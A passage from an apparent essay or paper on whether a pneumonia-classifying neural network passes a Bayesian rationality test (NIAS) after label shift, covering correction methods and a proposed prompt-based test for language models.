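| Cost of network A's labels at nine to one | 600 | 540 |
| Cost of labelling everyone "clear" | 1,800 | 360 |

A Bayesian agent with the same signal would adjust if told about the change. The prior odds of illness have fallen from 1:4 to 1:24, so the agent would divide every patient's odds by six. The group whose risk was 30% now has a risk of 6.7%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the agent would label everyone "clear". Network A does not adjust, and it fails NIAS on the new patients.

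The failure follows from the theory's definitions, since Caplin and colleagues require the modelled agent's prior to match the class frequencies in the data. A smaller change might have gone unnoticed, because network A's labels stay optimal as long as between about 6% and 35% of patients are ill. Scores are more sensitive, since any change in the prior makes previously calibrated scores too high or too low.

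Engineers have long known how to correct for label shift. Marco Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 for adjusting a classifier's outputs to new class frequencies. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's own labels, without knowing the new patients' true classes. If *q* is the share of patients who are ill, network A should label a share

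0.9*q* + 0.525(1 − *q*)

of the images "pneumonia". It now labels 54% of them "pneumonia", so *q* must be 4%. This works only if the images within each class have not changed, which a new X-ray machine could easily upset. With the correction, the system as a whole behaves like the Bayesian agent, but the engineers supplied the part that responds to the new prior.

A defender of the economic account could reply that nobody told the network about the change. An agent that still believed 20% of patients were ill would give the same labels as network A, so the account can fit the result by keeping the prior from training. This repair is reasonable if the analyst takes the prior from the training data in advance. It predicts that the labels will stay the same until someone retrains or corrects the network.

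If the analyst instead uses the new frequencies and infers the utilities from the labels, the results are misleading. The range of cost ratios that would make network A's labels optimal shifts from 2.3–19 to 14–114, which excludes the nine-to-one ratio in the training loss. The network appears to give more weight to missed cases, although only the mix of patients has changed.

Language models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can state the new frequencies in the prompt. If the model uses this information as a Bayesian would, lowering the stated share of pneumonia cases from 20% to 4% should reduce the odds it assigns to pneumonia by a factor of six for every patient.
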